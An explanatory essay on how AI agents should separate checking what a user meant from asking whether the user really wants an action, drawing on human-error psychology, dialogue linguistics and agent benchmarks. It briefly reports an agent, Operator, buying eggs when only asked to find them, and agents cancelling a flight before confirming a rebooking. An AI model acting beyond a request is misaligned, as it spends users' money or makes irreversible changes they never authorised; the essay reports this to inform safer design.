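# Confirming what the user meant and asking whether they really want it

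## The two questions an agent may ask before it acts

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out actions for a user as well as answering questions. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing how agents behave around risk, lists managing files, running code, sending messages and making purchases among the things agents now do. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so designers have agents stop at certain points to check with the user. The agent may ask whether it has understood the instruction, or it may understand the instruction and ask whether the user really wants to go through with it.

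Suppose a user tells an agent, "Sell my index fund and put everything into Northwind shares." Northwind is an invented company. An index fund spreads money across many companies, so it loses little if any one of them collapses. The user has £40,000 in the fund, split between two accounts, and also has cash savings. The user once told the agent that the fund is for a house deposit next spring.

The agent could ask, "Which account, and does everything include your cash?" This is an **interpretation check**, a question or preview used to find out whether the agent has understood what the user meant. "My index fund" could be the holding in one account or in both, and "everything" could be the proceeds of the sale or all the user's money. Only the user knows which reading is right. A preview such as "I'll sell the fund in both accounts and leave your cash alone" also checks the agent's interpretation.

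Or the agent could say, "This is your deposit money. Do you still want to go ahead?" This is a **reconsideration prompt**, which invites the user to think again about a choice the agent has already understood. The user's answer won't tell the agent which account to sell from.

The danger in the Northwind trade is a **self-regarding risk**, meaning one that falls mainly on the person who chooses to run it. If Northwind collapses, the user loses the deposit, though a partner who was going to live in the house loses something too. In a scenario that Shang and colleagues use, by contrast, a user wants an agent to share customers' personal data outside the company. That risk falls on the customers, who never gave the instruction, so the agent has a reason to stop that is unrelated to the user's own good.

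Any honest answer to an interpretation check helps the agent do what the user asked. A reconsideration prompt reopens the user's decision, which needs its own justification because it risks what philosophers call paternalism.

### One button, several purposes

The two questions can look exactly alike on a screen. The user often sees a **permission request**, a pause in which the agent asks the user to authorise an action, whatever the reason. Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI launched in January 2025, used such requests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, it should ask for approval before finalizing any significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email. The kind of action triggers the pause, so the agent should pause for an order it may have misread, an order it has right but the user will regret, and a routine order for printer paper.

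A confirmation box might read "Sell £40,000 of index fund, buy Northwind", with buttons for Approve and Cancel. A user who meant only one of the accounts sees the figure and cancels, so the agent doesn't act on its misreading. Another user, who meant both accounts, sees the same figure and starts to wonder about the deposit. A careful reader would also notice if the agent had understood the request but picked a different company with a similar name. Whatever the user was thinking, clicking Approve also leaves a record that somebody authorised the trade.

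An agent's mistake in carrying out a task is easy to confuse with a misunderstanding of the task. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, distinguishes the two (OpenAI, 2025). An assistant that deletes all the files when asked to "clean up my desktop" has misunderstood the task, and OpenAI's remedies include clarifying questions. When an assistant understands the task but makes a mistake in carrying it out, OpenAI uses other measures, such as controlling side effects and expressing uncertainty.

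*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 263 paired tasks that tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should. In one case it describes, a user asks a travel agent to cancel the outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Leading models cancelled the flight before discovering that no suitable alternative existed, then told the user that the rebooking had failed. They interpreted the request correctly but executed the steps in the wrong order. Asking "which flight do you mean?" would not have helped, though a preview of the steps might have.

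OpenAI's documents describe more than one purpose for its confirmation prompts. The *Operator System Card* (January 2025) includes them in a set of safeguards against both hard-to-reverse errors by the model and harmful tasks that users request. The later system card for a version of Operator built on OpenAI's o3 model lists confirmations as a remedy for "model mistakes", meaning actions misaligned with the user's intent. That definition covers misread instructions and errors in carrying them out, but not instructions that the agent follows exactly and the user later regrets.

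A click on an approval prompt is weaker evidence of consent than it looks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Some of the tools it discusses, including Copilot CLI and Codex, separate a one-off approval from permission that lasts for a session or longer, so the user can tell how much they are allowing. But the user may still not understand the action they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) draws on 290 reports about agents working with files, and traces 105 of them partly to the way users reviewed the agent's actions. In 80 reports, users had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For example, someone who approves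 a routine-looking command to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains without knowing what it is.

Designers have plenty to decide about these pauses. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) sorts the choices under six headings:

- what the user approves
- how finely the approvals are divided
- what triggers the request
- which responses the user can give
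- how the design limits fatigue
- how much the user learns about the action

The list omits the purpose of the pause, which affects several of its items, including the responses the user can choose from. Approve and Cancel work poorly when the agent has misread a request, because cancelling doesn't tell the agent what was wrong. Some systems add an Edit option, which lets a user who meant only one account correct the order immediately. That option is little help to a user who is wondering whether to buy Northwind at all.

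Researchers who test agents have drawn part of the distinction. Shang and colleagues label an agent's responses, with one label for asking for missing information and another for asking for explicit confirmation. "Which account?" clearly gets the first label. The second would cover both "I'll sell from both accounts, correct?", which checks what the user meant, and "do you still want to go ahead?", which checks whether they really want it. Liu and colleagues treat an ambiguous action and a high-stakes action as separate reasons for an agent to hold back, but their general definition of holding back is the same for both: an explicit refusal or a request for clarification.

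### Slips, mistakes and misreadings

Whether a question can catch an error depends on how the action went wrong, and the psychology of human error helps distinguish the cases. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from a personal collection, to work out why people do things they never meant to do. Norman called these errors slips. The paper set aside errors in choosing goals and making decisions, which Norman elsewhere calls mistakes, in a classification developed with the psychologist James Reason.

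A **slip** is an action that differs from what the person intended. Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013) gives the example of pouring milk into a cup of coffee and then putting the cup in the refrigerator. A **mistake** is an action that matches the intention, but the intention rests on a false belief or a bad plan. In an example from Johnson's *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020), you order the memory card you meant to order, but you wrongly believe it is compatible with your camera.

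The same action can be a mistake or a slip. Johnson imagines someone who decides that everybody on a company email should see the reply, clicks Reply All, and learns afterwards that some of the recipients work elsewhere. That is a mistake. Someone who means to click Reply but hits Reply All has made a slip. The two emails could be identical, so nobody could tell which was which without knowing what each sender intended.

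Slips are the more common kind of error overall, according to *Lecture 7 Safety*, MIT CSAIL's course notes on interface design, because people spend most of their time on procedures they already know. But people make errors much more often per step when they are reasoning through something unfamiliar, as most people would be when moving a house deposit into a single company.

Both categories concern one person, who forms the intention and also performs the action. When someone else performs the action, a third kind of error becomes possible. This is a **misreading**, in which the agent takes the instruction to mean something the user did not mean. If you put your own coffee cup in the refrigerator, you have not misunderstood your own request. (Norman's 1981 scheme includes errors that arise when a person specifies an intention too vaguely, but these still involve only one person.) Johnson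 points out that when a voice assistant mishears, the error is the system's, and the user has neither slipped nor made a mistake.

Agents have many chances to misunderstand what a user meant, because users rarely spell everything out. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) expects a model acting as an agent to fill in missing details on its own while carefully controlling side effects, and the model can get any of those details wrong.

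A writer in the NZ Herald (February 2025) asked Operator to find cheap eggs, then learned from a credit card app alert that it had bought a dozen for US$13.19, more than double the price on another site it had looked at. The writer had done nothing wrong, and could not establish whether Operator took "find" to mean "buy" or understood the request and made a mistake later.

In January 2018 emergency officials in Hawaii planned a missile drill. The employee at the controls did not realise it was a drill, so he or she deliberately sent a real alert to the whole state and clicked Yes on the confirmation screen. Johnson finds it unclear whether to call this a slip or a mistake, because the officials did not intend the alert, while the employee intended it and was wrong. The case is easier to classify if misreadings are counted as well as slips and mistakes, since the employee misread the officials'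 instruction as an agent might misread a user's. The confirmation question went to the employee, who had no doubt about what to do, rather than to the officials, who could have answered "drill".

### What each question can catch

An interpretation check can catch a misreading because the person who gave the instruction answers it. If the user meant only the fund and the agent proposes to spend the cash savings too, the user will object.

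A confirmation can also catch the user's slips. Suppose the user meant to sell a bond fund but typed "index fund". The agent has read the words correctly, but "I'm about to sell your index fund" will surprise the user and alert them to the mistake. Norman describes the same effect when someone reaching for a capital W presses the shortcut that closes the window. They don't expect a box asking about closing it, so they notice what they did. Norman would also have systems query unusual amounts of money, because these can result from slips. There are about 1,000 Korean won to the dollar, so someone who means to send a thousand dollars but types the won figure into the dollar field asks to send a million.

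Confirmation misses most mistakes. A user who believes that Northwind is itself a broad fund will agree to "sell the index fund, buy Northwind" because that is what they intend. The check helps only if the preview happens to include the fact the user has wrong. Norman describes deciding to close a window of temporary notes and accepting the expected confirmation box without reading it. The wrong window was active, and the work in it was unsaved. Norman concludes that warnings are "surprisingly ineffective against mistakes". The evidence is one designer's worked examples, with no experiment, and Norman says the window case was partly a slip. The reasoning is still hard to fault for a plain readback, because the user is comparing the agent's words with an intention that is itself mistaken.

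Reconsideration prompts are meant to prevent mistakes, but a bare "are you sure?" does this poorly because, as Norman observes, people who have just requested something are usually certain they want it. The Northwind prompt has a better chance of working because it opens with "This is your deposit money", a fact the user may have overlooked. That fits Johnson's main advice on preventing mistakes, which is to give people accurate information in a form they can easily understand.

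A reconsideration prompt may also catch a slip if it names the trade and the user reads it. It is almost useless when the agent has misread the request. For example, a user who is thinking of the fund in one account may answer "yes, go ahead", and the agent then sells both holdings and spends the cash, with the user's approval on record.

Users can also get so used to either question that they answer it without thinking. Johnson gives the case of a user who closes a document after an hour's editing and automatically clicks Yes when the box asks whether to close without saving. The safeguard has then produced a new slip, because clicking Yes has become part of the routine.

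Now suppose the user has made no error. They remember the deposit, have read up on Northwind, and want the shares anyway. The agent still needs to ask "Which account?", but asking "Do you still want to go ahead?" would only make them repeat a decision they have already made.

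## How to tell the two questions apart

The same wording can serve for either question. If the agent answers the Northwind instruction with "Forty thousand pounds?", it may be checking that it has the right figure or inviting the user to think about how much money that is. In an example from Fernández's (2016) lecture slides, *Fundamentals of Linguistic Interaction*, someone mentions a great tapas restaurant in Utrecht, and the listener replies "Utrecht?" The listener may not have caught the name, may not know what it refers to, or may be wondering about the suggestion behind the remark.

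Linguists who study dialogue classify questions like these by which part of the exchange has not yet succeeded. Confirming what the user meant fits easily into this scheme, but asking whether they really want it is harder to place.

### From paying attention to agreeing

The scheme comes from the psychologist Herbert Clark's *Grounding* (1996). A listener has to pay attention, hear the words, understand what the speaker means, and take up what the speaker proposes, which Clark calls uptake. In one of Clark's recorded conversations, Roger asks Nina whether she and her husband have a car. Nina isn't sure she heard the end of the sentence, so she says "have a car?" She answers no only after Roger confirms it.

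Each level depends on the ones below it. *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications* (Benotti and Blackburn, 2021) illustrates this with Anna, who tells Barny to sit down. If Barny sits because she told him to, Anna knows that he was paying attention, heard her and understood her. If she spoke in Spanish and he only repeats the word, she knows he heard it, but he may not know what it means.

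A person can understand a request without agreeing to it. Clark (1996), in *Joint projects*, describes an interviewer who asks a prospective student which modern poets she has been reading. The student could refuse to tell him "even though she has understood".

Clark put understanding the speaker's purpose and agreeing to it close together at the top of the ladder. Schlöder and Fernández (2015), in *Clarifying Intentions in Dialogue*, argue that the two are separate. They divide uptake into **intention recognition**, where the listener works out what the speaker is trying to get done, and **intention adoption**, where the listener accepts it. The sample clarifications in the table are theirs, and the last column adds what an agent might ask about Northwind.

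| Level | What has to happen | Sample clarification | An agent's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | The two attend to each other | "Are you talking to me?" | "Was that message for me?" |
| Perception | The listener hears the words | "What did you say?" | "Did you say Northwind or Southwind?" |
| Understanding | The listener grasps their meaning | "What did you mean?" | "Which account?" |
| Intention recognition | The listener grasps what the speaker wants done | "What do you want?" | "Shall I place the order, or do you only want a price?" |
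| Intention adoption | The listener accepts it | "Why should we do this?" | "Why put it all into one company?" |

### Can people tell recognition from adoption?

Schlöder and Fernández tested their distinction on the AMI Meeting Corpus, which contains about 42,000 turns of talk from meetings in which four people play a team designing a television remote control. Earlier studies had mostly used people working through a set task, such as building a model. Schlöder and Fernández wanted looser conversation because people with a set task mostly take it for granted that they will do it, so they have little reason to ask why.

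Schlöder and Fernández searched the meetings automatically for exchanges in which one person says something, a second person opens a turn with a question about it, and the first person answers. The search found 338 questions. Two expert annotators then sorted the questions using the surrounding conversation, overlapping on a third of them. Of the 338, 53 were about recognising an intention and 77 were about adopting one. When a participant said "I think that's all" and another asked "Meeting's over?", the second was trying to work out what the first intended. When someone called a motion very unnatural and got the reply "Do you think?", the listener understood the point but had not yet accepted it. Of the remaining questions, 78 concerned lower-level problems such as mishearing, 90 weren't clarifications at all, and 40 were ambiguous.

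The annotators agreed fairly well on the questions they both saw. Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.76 for sorting questions into five categories and 0.82 for separating questions about intentions from all the others. The paper doesn't report agreement separately for recognition against adoption, the comparison that matters most for agents. The search also missed roughly half of the clarifications in the meetings. So the study is decent evidence that trained people can tell the two kinds of question apart when they have plenty of context, but it provides little evidence about whether a user could do so at a glance.

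In a pilot, some annotators struggled to tell adoption questions from questions that move the conversation on without clarifying anything. Both "Why should we do this?" and the reconsideration prompt barely count as clarifying questions.

### Where the agent's questions belong

The interpretation check belongs at the levels of understanding and intention recognition. In *Uptake, Clarification and Argumentation*, Schlöder (2014) imagines someone asking "Can you get the butter?" The reply "Salted or unsalted?" asks what "the butter" means, just as "Which account?" asks what "my index fund" means. The reply "Should I bring it to you?" asks whether the speaker is making a request or asking about an ability. If Operator took "find cheap eggs" as an order to buy them, it failed at this level, and asking "Do you want me to buy them?" would have corrected the misunderstanding.

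Other researchers draw the lower boundaries differently. In *Instruction Clarification Requests in Multimodal Collaborative Dialogue Games*, Madureira and Schlangen (2023) studied 9,993 games in which one player describes a clip-art scene and another tries to reproduce it. About 11% of the drawer's messages asked for more detail about an instruction. Madureira and Schlangen place all of these requests at uptake, because the drawer has understood the words but still can't act with enough certainty. Their classification hardly matters here, because a drawer who asks about the size of a tree is still trying to find out what the other player meant.

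Adoption fits the reconsideration prompt less closely, partly because it covers too much. Schlöder and Fernández include requests for information that the listener needs to carry out the proposal, such as "How do you do it?" An agent that asks for a password is at this level, but it isn't asking the user to reconsider.

It also seems to leave out the typical case. Someone who asks "Why should we do this?" is withholding their own agreement. An agent that says "This is your deposit money. Do you still want to go ahead?" may not be withholding anything, since it will place the order as soon as the user says yes, with or without a reason.

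The prompt fits better once one asks whose agreement is in doubt. According to Clark's *Joint commitment* (1996), two people who commit to a shared purpose must each know what it is, be able and willing to do their part, and believe that they have all this in common. The willingness condition applies to both the proposer and the listener. For Schlöder, the proposer needs a positive reason to propose something, while a cooperative listener only needs to have no reason against it. Listeners can ask about either side of the proposal. A shop assistant who answers a request for alcohol with "Are you twenty one?" is checking for a legal reason not to sell, while a listener who asks "Are you sure?" may be checking what the proposer knows.

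When an agent asks a user to reconsider a risk that falls only on the user, it is asking about the proposer's side. The agent has no objection of its own to the Northwind trade and is asking whether the user's reasons are sound. When a user wants to share customers' personal data, the agent's hesitation is on the listener's side, like the shop assistant's.

This also helps explain why a reconsideration prompt can sound like an objection. *Clarification Requests at the Level of Uptake*, by Schlöder and Fernández, quotes an exchange in which one speaker suggests that another pop in and collect some fishing magazines. The other asks "Why?", and the first replies "Well why not?" People expect a cooperative listener to ask for reasons only if the listener has something against the idea. A user may therefore hear reluctance in "Do you still want to go ahead?" even when the agent has none. An interpretation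 check such as "Which account?" can give the opposite impression, suggesting that the agent is happy with everything else. Madureira and Schlangen cite research on robots by Jackson and Williams, who warn that merely asking for clarification can imply a willingness to obey.

### Three tests

The levels describe what a question is for, but a designer who is looking at a particular prompt needs something easier to apply. Three tests help:

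1. If the agent were certain what the user meant, would the question still have a point?
2. What would a "no" mean: "you misread me" or "I have changed my mind"?
3. What would the agent need to learn to drop the question?

One test is whether the question would still be useful if the agent knew for sure what the user meant. If it knew that the user meant both accounts, asking "Which account?" would be pointless, but asking "Do you still want to go ahead?" would be as useful as before.

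Linguists have a similar test. Benotti and Blackburn credit Malte Gabsdil with observing that a request for clarification can't follow an acknowledgement. If someone says "There's only two people in the class", the reply "Two people?" sounds natural, but "OK, two people?" sounds odd. When a sergeant reports an accident, though, a lieutenant can say "OK. Who is hurt?", because the lieutenant is asking for new information. Benotti and Blackburn note that "OK" can mean anything from "I heard you" to "I've done it", which weakens the test, so their version states what the listener has already achieved. For an agent, "I know which account you mean. Which account?" is nonsense, while "I know what you want me to do. Do you still want it done?" makes sense.

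Some agents are designed as if certainty about the request were enough. In Matsnev's (2026) *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, the agent gives two numbers at every step, one for its confidence that the next action will help complete the task and one for its uncertainty about the request. The uncertainty runs from 0 when the goal is fully specified to 1 when critical details are missing. The agent asks for clarification whenever the uncertainty passes a set threshold. On a set of simulated household tasks, half of them deliberately vague, the agents' score for asking at the right times was on average 73% higher than with a method that used a single confidence number. But neither of Matsnev's two numbers measures doubt about whether the user has chosen well, so an agent that knows which account to use and how to place the order would buy the Northwind shares.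 Matsnev's scoring also counts any question about a fully specified task as a false alarm. This is sensible for measuring clarification, but it would count even a well-judged reconsideration prompt as an error.

Being certain what the user meant doesn't make an agent's question a reconsideration prompt, since the agent could be just as certain when it asks for a password. The meaning of a "no" also helps tell the questions apart. If the user says no to "I'll sell from both accounts", the agent has the wrong plan and should correct it and carry on. A user who says no to "Do you still want to go ahead?" has withdrawn the instruction, so the agent should stop. Neither meaning applies to a password request.

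Answers also help tell the two questions apart in human conversation, so the annotators of the AMI meetings looked at the reply to each question. But people sometimes answer the wrong question first. In an exchange that Benotti and Blackburn reproduce, George mentions a piece of spunyarn, the listener says "Spunyarn?", and George confirms the word. The listener then has to ask "What's spunyarn?" and learns that it is tarred rope.

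The last test is what the agent would need to learn to skip the question. It could skip "Which account?" if it found that only one account holds an index fund, or that the user had named the account in an earlier message. To skip "Do you still want to go ahead?", it would need to learn that the user had the deposit in mind and had thought the risk over, which information about the accounts wouldn't show. If nothing it could learn about the user would let it skip the question, the question is probably a fixed permission request that appears before every order.

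An agent that pauses before a high-stakes action may be confirming what the user meant rather than asking them to reconsider. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that people aim for understanding that is good enough for their current purposes. For example, people will repeat back a book's identification number but wouldn't do the same with casual gossip. Benotti and Blackburn suggest that people also ask for more clarification when an action is irreversible. In the dialogues they analysed, one player guided another through a simulated world, and both stood to lose money if they pressed the wrong buttons. More than half of the clarifications were about how to act on an instruction, such as "do I have to go back up the steps?", compared with 12% in a set of travel bookings. The two sets of dialogues differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the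 effect of irreversibility. Still, an agent asked to make a £40,000 sale has good reason to confirm the account, even if it has no view on whether the sale is wise.

### Hard cases

"Does everything include your cash?" is an interpretation check. People often say "everything" loosely, and the Northwind user may have meant only the proceeds of the sale. If the agent were certain of this, for example because the user had earlier mentioned keeping the cash for emergencies, it would have no reason to ask. A "no" would mean "that isn't what I meant", although hearing the cash mentioned might also give the user second thoughts. If the user answers "yes, all of it" and the agent then asks whether that is wise, the second question is a reconsideration prompt.

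The two questions are harder to tell apart when an amount is ten times the usual one. Suppose a user who puts £200 into a savings account every month types £2,000. The agent has read the digits correctly but can't be certain what the user meant, because an extra zero is an easy slip and the user may equally well have decided to save more. Asking "Is £2,000 right? It's usually £200" is an interpretation check, since the agent would have no reason to ask if it knew the user meant £2,000. A "no" would mean "I typed it wrong", and the agent would then correct the figure and make the transfer, just as it would if it had misread the amount itself.

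Here the strangeness of the instruction is evidence about what the user meant. The title of *Are you telling me to put glasses on the dog?* (2023), another study of the clip-art game, shows the same kind of doubt. Nobody is worse off if a cartoon dog wears glasses, so a player who asks this is only checking what the other player meant. When money is involved, a strange instruction can raise doubts about both what the user meant and whether they really want it, and the agent should settle the figure first. If the user confirms £2,000 and the agent replies "That's a lot more than usual, are you sure?", it is questioning the user's decision rather than checking for a slip.

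Next, a user says "delete the old folder". Only one folder fits that description, and it holds the only copy of some family photographs. If the agent asks and the user answers no, the most likely reason is that they didn't know the photographs were there. The agent hasn't misread the words, and the user hasn't changed their mind, because they never considered losing the photographs. The case still resembles one for a reconsideration prompt, because asking is useful even when the agent is certain which folder the user meant. The agent could skip the question only if it learned that the user knows what the folder contains, for example from "delete the old folder, photos and all".

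Side effects raise the same problem. Suppose a user says "close my old email account", and the agent can see that the user's bank sends password resets to that address. The instruction is clear, and the agent could carry it out as meant. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) deals with cases like this, where the user and the agent have different pictures of the world and a request that makes sense to the user fails to achieve their goal. It tests whether four language models can detect such differences and ask questions that bring out the user's real aim. In the email example, the agent hardly needs to ask about the user's aims, because it already has the fact that the user is missing.

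Circumstances may also change after the user gives an instruction. On Monday the user tells the agent to buy Northwind shares when the market opens on Thursday. On Wednesday Northwind's auditor resigns. The agent knows what the user meant on Monday, but it still has reason to ask whether the user wants the shares. If the user says no, they could mean "I've changed my mind now that I've heard the news". They could also mean "I obviously didn't want you to go ahead if something like this happened", in which case the instruction had an unspoken condition and going ahead would have been a misreading. The agent could skip the question if it learned that the user had seen the news and left the order in place.

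### Missing knowledge calls for disclosure

In each of the last three cases, the user may not know what following the instruction will do, a little like John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe. "What did you mean?" is the wrong question, since the instruction was clear. Asking "Do you still want to?" isn't much better on its own, because the user still doesn't know about the consequence that might change their answer.

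These cases call for **disclosure**, which means telling the user a relevant fact they may not know, whether or not a question follows. The agent can say, "The old folder has the only copy of your photos from 2019." It doesn't have to work out beforehand what has gone wrong, because the reply will usually show it:

- "Not that folder, the one on my desktop" means that the agent misread the instruction after all.
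- "I thought those were backed up, so keep them" means that the user was making a mistake.
- "I know, delete it" means that there was no error.

After the last reply, a further "Are you sure?" would be a plain reconsideration prompt and would need its own justification.

The agent should disclose the fact before it acts and, if the action is hard to undo, wait for a reply. Learning about the photographs after they are gone doesn't help the user. The agent should mention only facts that the user may well not know and that could plausibly change what they want done, rather than every consequence.

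Whether a statement counts as disclosure depends on what the user already knows. "This is your deposit money" is a borderline example. The user told the agent about the deposit, but may not have it in mind when making the trade. If they already have it in mind, the statement adds no information, and its only use is to make them reconsider.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

Someone might object that the distinction is always blurred, because what people mean depends on what they want. A person who says "delete the old folder" means something like "get rid of the things I don't need", and they do need the photographs. On this view, an agent that deletes the photographs has misunderstood the user, and asking about them is just a deeper check of what the user meant. One could even say that the Northwind user means "make good use of my savings", so a warning about the deposit also checks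 what they meant.

People often do give instructions before they have settled the details. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that users can't realistically anticipate everything an assistant will need to know, and that clarification can help them decide what to communicate. The user who said "everything" may never have thought about the cash. If so, when the agent asks, the user makes a decision on the spot instead of reporting an earlier one. This is still different from reconsidering, because the user had not yet decided anything about the cash.

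The mistake in the objection is treating everything a user wants as part of what they told the agent to do. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) sets a useful limit by calling a request underspecified when the words and the available context together fail to determine a single intended sequence of actions. The Northwind request is underspecified at first, but once the user has said "both accounts, not the cash", only one sequence is left. The worry about the deposit is a reason for the user to prefer a different instruction, and doesn't add another possible sequence to the one they gave.

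Without a stopping point like this, an agent could treat any choice that seemed bad for the user as a sign that it had misheard, and keep asking what the user "really" meant until it got an answer it liked better. A user who says "I know it's the deposit, and I know I could lose it" has been clear about the trade-off, and an agent that still wants to object should do so openly.

Some cases are still hard to sort. Unspoken conditions like the one in the auditor example are part of what people mean, and it can be hard to tell which conditions a user took for granted. Even the expert annotators of the AMI meetings, who could read what came before and after a question, found some questions ambiguous. An agent usually has to choose its words before seeing a reply, so it will often be less sure than the annotators were. It can still tell the user about the photographs or the auditor and see how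 they respond.

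## Interpretation checks and how well they catch misreadings

An interpretation check needs little justification, because it helps the agent do what the user asked. It costs the user only time and attention.

The burden of these checks adds up, though. People hand tasks to an agent partly so they can stop thinking about them, and a question that arrives during a meeting may hold up the work for an hour. An agent that looks hard enough can find another reading of almost any instruction, so it needs a rule for when to ask.

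### When to ask

An agent should ask when the loss that asking prevents, on average, is greater than the cost of the interruption:

chance of misreading × share of misreadings the check catches × loss from acting on the wrong reading > cost of asking

Suppose an agent is about to buy something, and there is a 10% chance it has misread the request. Acting on the wrong reading would cost the user £500, and a check would catch 90% of misreadings. Checking then saves an average of 10% × 90% × £500 = £45. If the interruption costs the user about £2 in time and attention, the agent should check. If the chance of a misreading is only 0.2%, the saving drops to £0.90 and the agent should go ahead without checking.

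With these figures, asking saves more than it costs when the chance of a misreading is above about 0.44%, or one in 225, so an agent that is 99% sure it has understood should still ask. If the wrong reading would cost only £20, the agent should ask only if the chance of a misreading was above 11%.

The loss in the formula is the cost of correcting the mistake, which may be much less than the value of the transaction. If the user can return the wrong item for £5 and there is a 10% chance of a misreading, checking saves only £0.45 on average, so the agent should buy the item and let the user correct any mistake. Norman calls the Undo command perhaps the most powerful tool for limiting the damage from errors, and here being able to return the item also removes the need for a question. The Northwind trade is harder to undo. The user could buy the index fund back, but the price may have moved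 and they may owe tax on the sale.

The computer scientist Eric Horvitz applied this kind of reasoning to software assistants in 1999, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. The paper's example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked when it was moderate, and went ahead when it was high. The cut-off points depended on how good or bad each outcome would be for the user. Microsoft's more recent design guidance, *Disambiguate before acting*, similarly suggests leaving the user alone when the system is confident enough, asking when it is unsure, and perhaps switching the feature off when its confidence is extremely low.

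The £2 is hard to estimate because an unnecessary question also affects later ones. A user who has approved twenty correct previews will probably read the next one less carefully, so the check will catch fewer misreadings. An agent that counts only the seconds spent on the current question will ask too often.

### Estimating the chance of a misreading

To apply the rule, an agent needs to estimate roughly how likely it is to have misread the request. It can rate its own uncertainty from 0 to 1, as in Matsnev's method, which requires the agent to ask at 0.5 or above. The prompt defines 0.5 as the point where the user probably has a preference they haven't stated.

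Matsnev also tried this on simulated shopping, deleting words such as "black" or "leather" from half the instructions. GLM-4.7 asked about 83% of the incomplete shopping requests, while GPT-5.1 asked about only 11%. GPT-5.1 did better on the household tasks, where it asked about 48% of the incomplete requests, and 94% of the requests it asked about really were incomplete. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 cut that first figure from 48% to 4%, so a badly chosen threshold can remove nearly all the benefit. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may rate themselves better.

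The extra rating may also have made the agents slightly worse at their tasks. Across all the tests, they completed 28.6% of tasks when they gave a single confidence number and 27.0% when they also rated the request. A drop this small could be partly chance. But when Matsnev looked at tasks that only the agents giving a single number had completed, the agents that also rated the request had often spent much of their reasoning on whether it was vague, leaving little for the task.

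Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate small model to ask the questions. They rewarded it for how much each question and answer helped it predict the user's true goal, which they knew because the tasks came from a benchmark:

reward = log P(goal, given the conversation, question and answer) − log P(goal, given the conversation alone)

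Here P is the probability that the model assigns to the written goal. The researchers average the logarithms over the length of the text so that long goals don't count for more. The reward is positive if the answer to a question makes the true goal more likely, negative if it makes the goal less likely, and zero if the model asks nothing. The model therefore learns to ask only when the answer is likely to be informative. The simulated user gave details only in reply to specific, relevant questions. Otherwise the model could have been rewarded for asking vague questions and letting the user volunteer everything.

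The training tasks came from the retail part of τ-Bench, a benchmark in which agents use software tools to help simulated customers. The researchers tested the model on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with them. The model asked 1.2 questions per task, which added only 0.3 steps overall. A larger model without this training asked more than twice as many questions, and the success rate was 23.0%, slightly lower than with no questions.

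When Deng and colleagues rewarded one of the agents for asking questions that another language model rated highly, the agent did worse than it had with no questions at all. Asking more questions didn't always help either. As the researchers raised the maximum number of questions, the success rate rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that extra questions clutter the conversation and distract the agent.

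Even perfect questions fix only failures caused by misunderstanding. When Deng and colleagues gave one agent the full instructions from the start, it completed 18% of its tasks, compared with 15.4% when the instructions were vague, so most of its failures must have had other causes. The method is also less suited to risky actions, because the agent asks after it has used a tool and seen the result. That is fine for a failed search, but if the agent has just sold the index fund, it is too late to ask which account the user meant.

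*Risk-Controlled Commitment in Instruction-Following Agents* (2026) describes a check in which a language model turns the instruction into a goal and the agent acts only if its confidence in that goal is above a threshold. The researchers choose the threshold by testing several on practice instructions. They keep those that hold the rate of acting on a wrong goal below 5% when the instruction is unclear, with a margin for sampling error, then pick the one that lets the agent act on the largest number of clear instructions.

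They tested this in a simple grid world where some instructions were ambiguous, contradictory or empty. On new tests, the error rate stayed below 5% for the Gemma and Qwen models but not for Llama, so a designer can't assume the target will hold for every model. The agent in this study holds back instead of asking, but the same threshold could trigger a question. The researchers also tried having a model control every step, without an explicit way to hold back. This used vastly more computation and didn't improve the decision about whether to act.

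None of these methods takes account of how much is at stake. An agent with a fixed threshold asks about selling a house deposit only at the same level of doubt as it would about buying a shirt, whereas the formula would have it ask about the deposit at a much lower level. The methods also can't help when an agent is confidently wrong, because an agent that has settled on the wrong account without doubt won't ask. In all of Matsnev's tests, GPT-5.1 was more confident in its actions than its success rate justified.

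### What each form of check can miss

An open question, such as "What do you mean by everything?", lets the user give an answer the agent hasn't thought of. But it takes the most effort to answer, and the reply may be as vague as the instruction ("all of it"). The agent also has to know which part of the instruction to ask about. It might clear up "everything" and still misunderstand "my index fund".

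Offering a choice, such as "Only the proceeds of the sale, or your cash savings as well?", is easier on the user. This fails when the right reading isn't on the list. For example, a user who wants to invest the proceeds but hold back £5,000 may pick the nearer option. Microsoft warns against options that are irrelevant or too similar, and suggests letting users ask for a new set. When there are many possibilities, it recommends putting the most likely one first. That saves time, but a hurried user may pick whatever comes first.

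A paraphrase can reveal a misreading the agent didn't suspect, but only if it is more precise than the original instruction. "You'd like to sell your index fund and move everything into Northwind" is no more precise, so the user will agree, the agent will still be wrong about what "everything" covers, and both will be more confident than before. A paraphrase can also describe the user's aim correctly but leave out the step that will cause trouble.

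A preview shows the user the exact action, including the accounts, the amounts and the order of the steps. It can reveal a misreading even when the agent has no doubts, and it can reveal steps in the wrong order, as in the AgentAbstain flight case. But the user has to compare the preview with what they wanted, and people tend to skim long previews.

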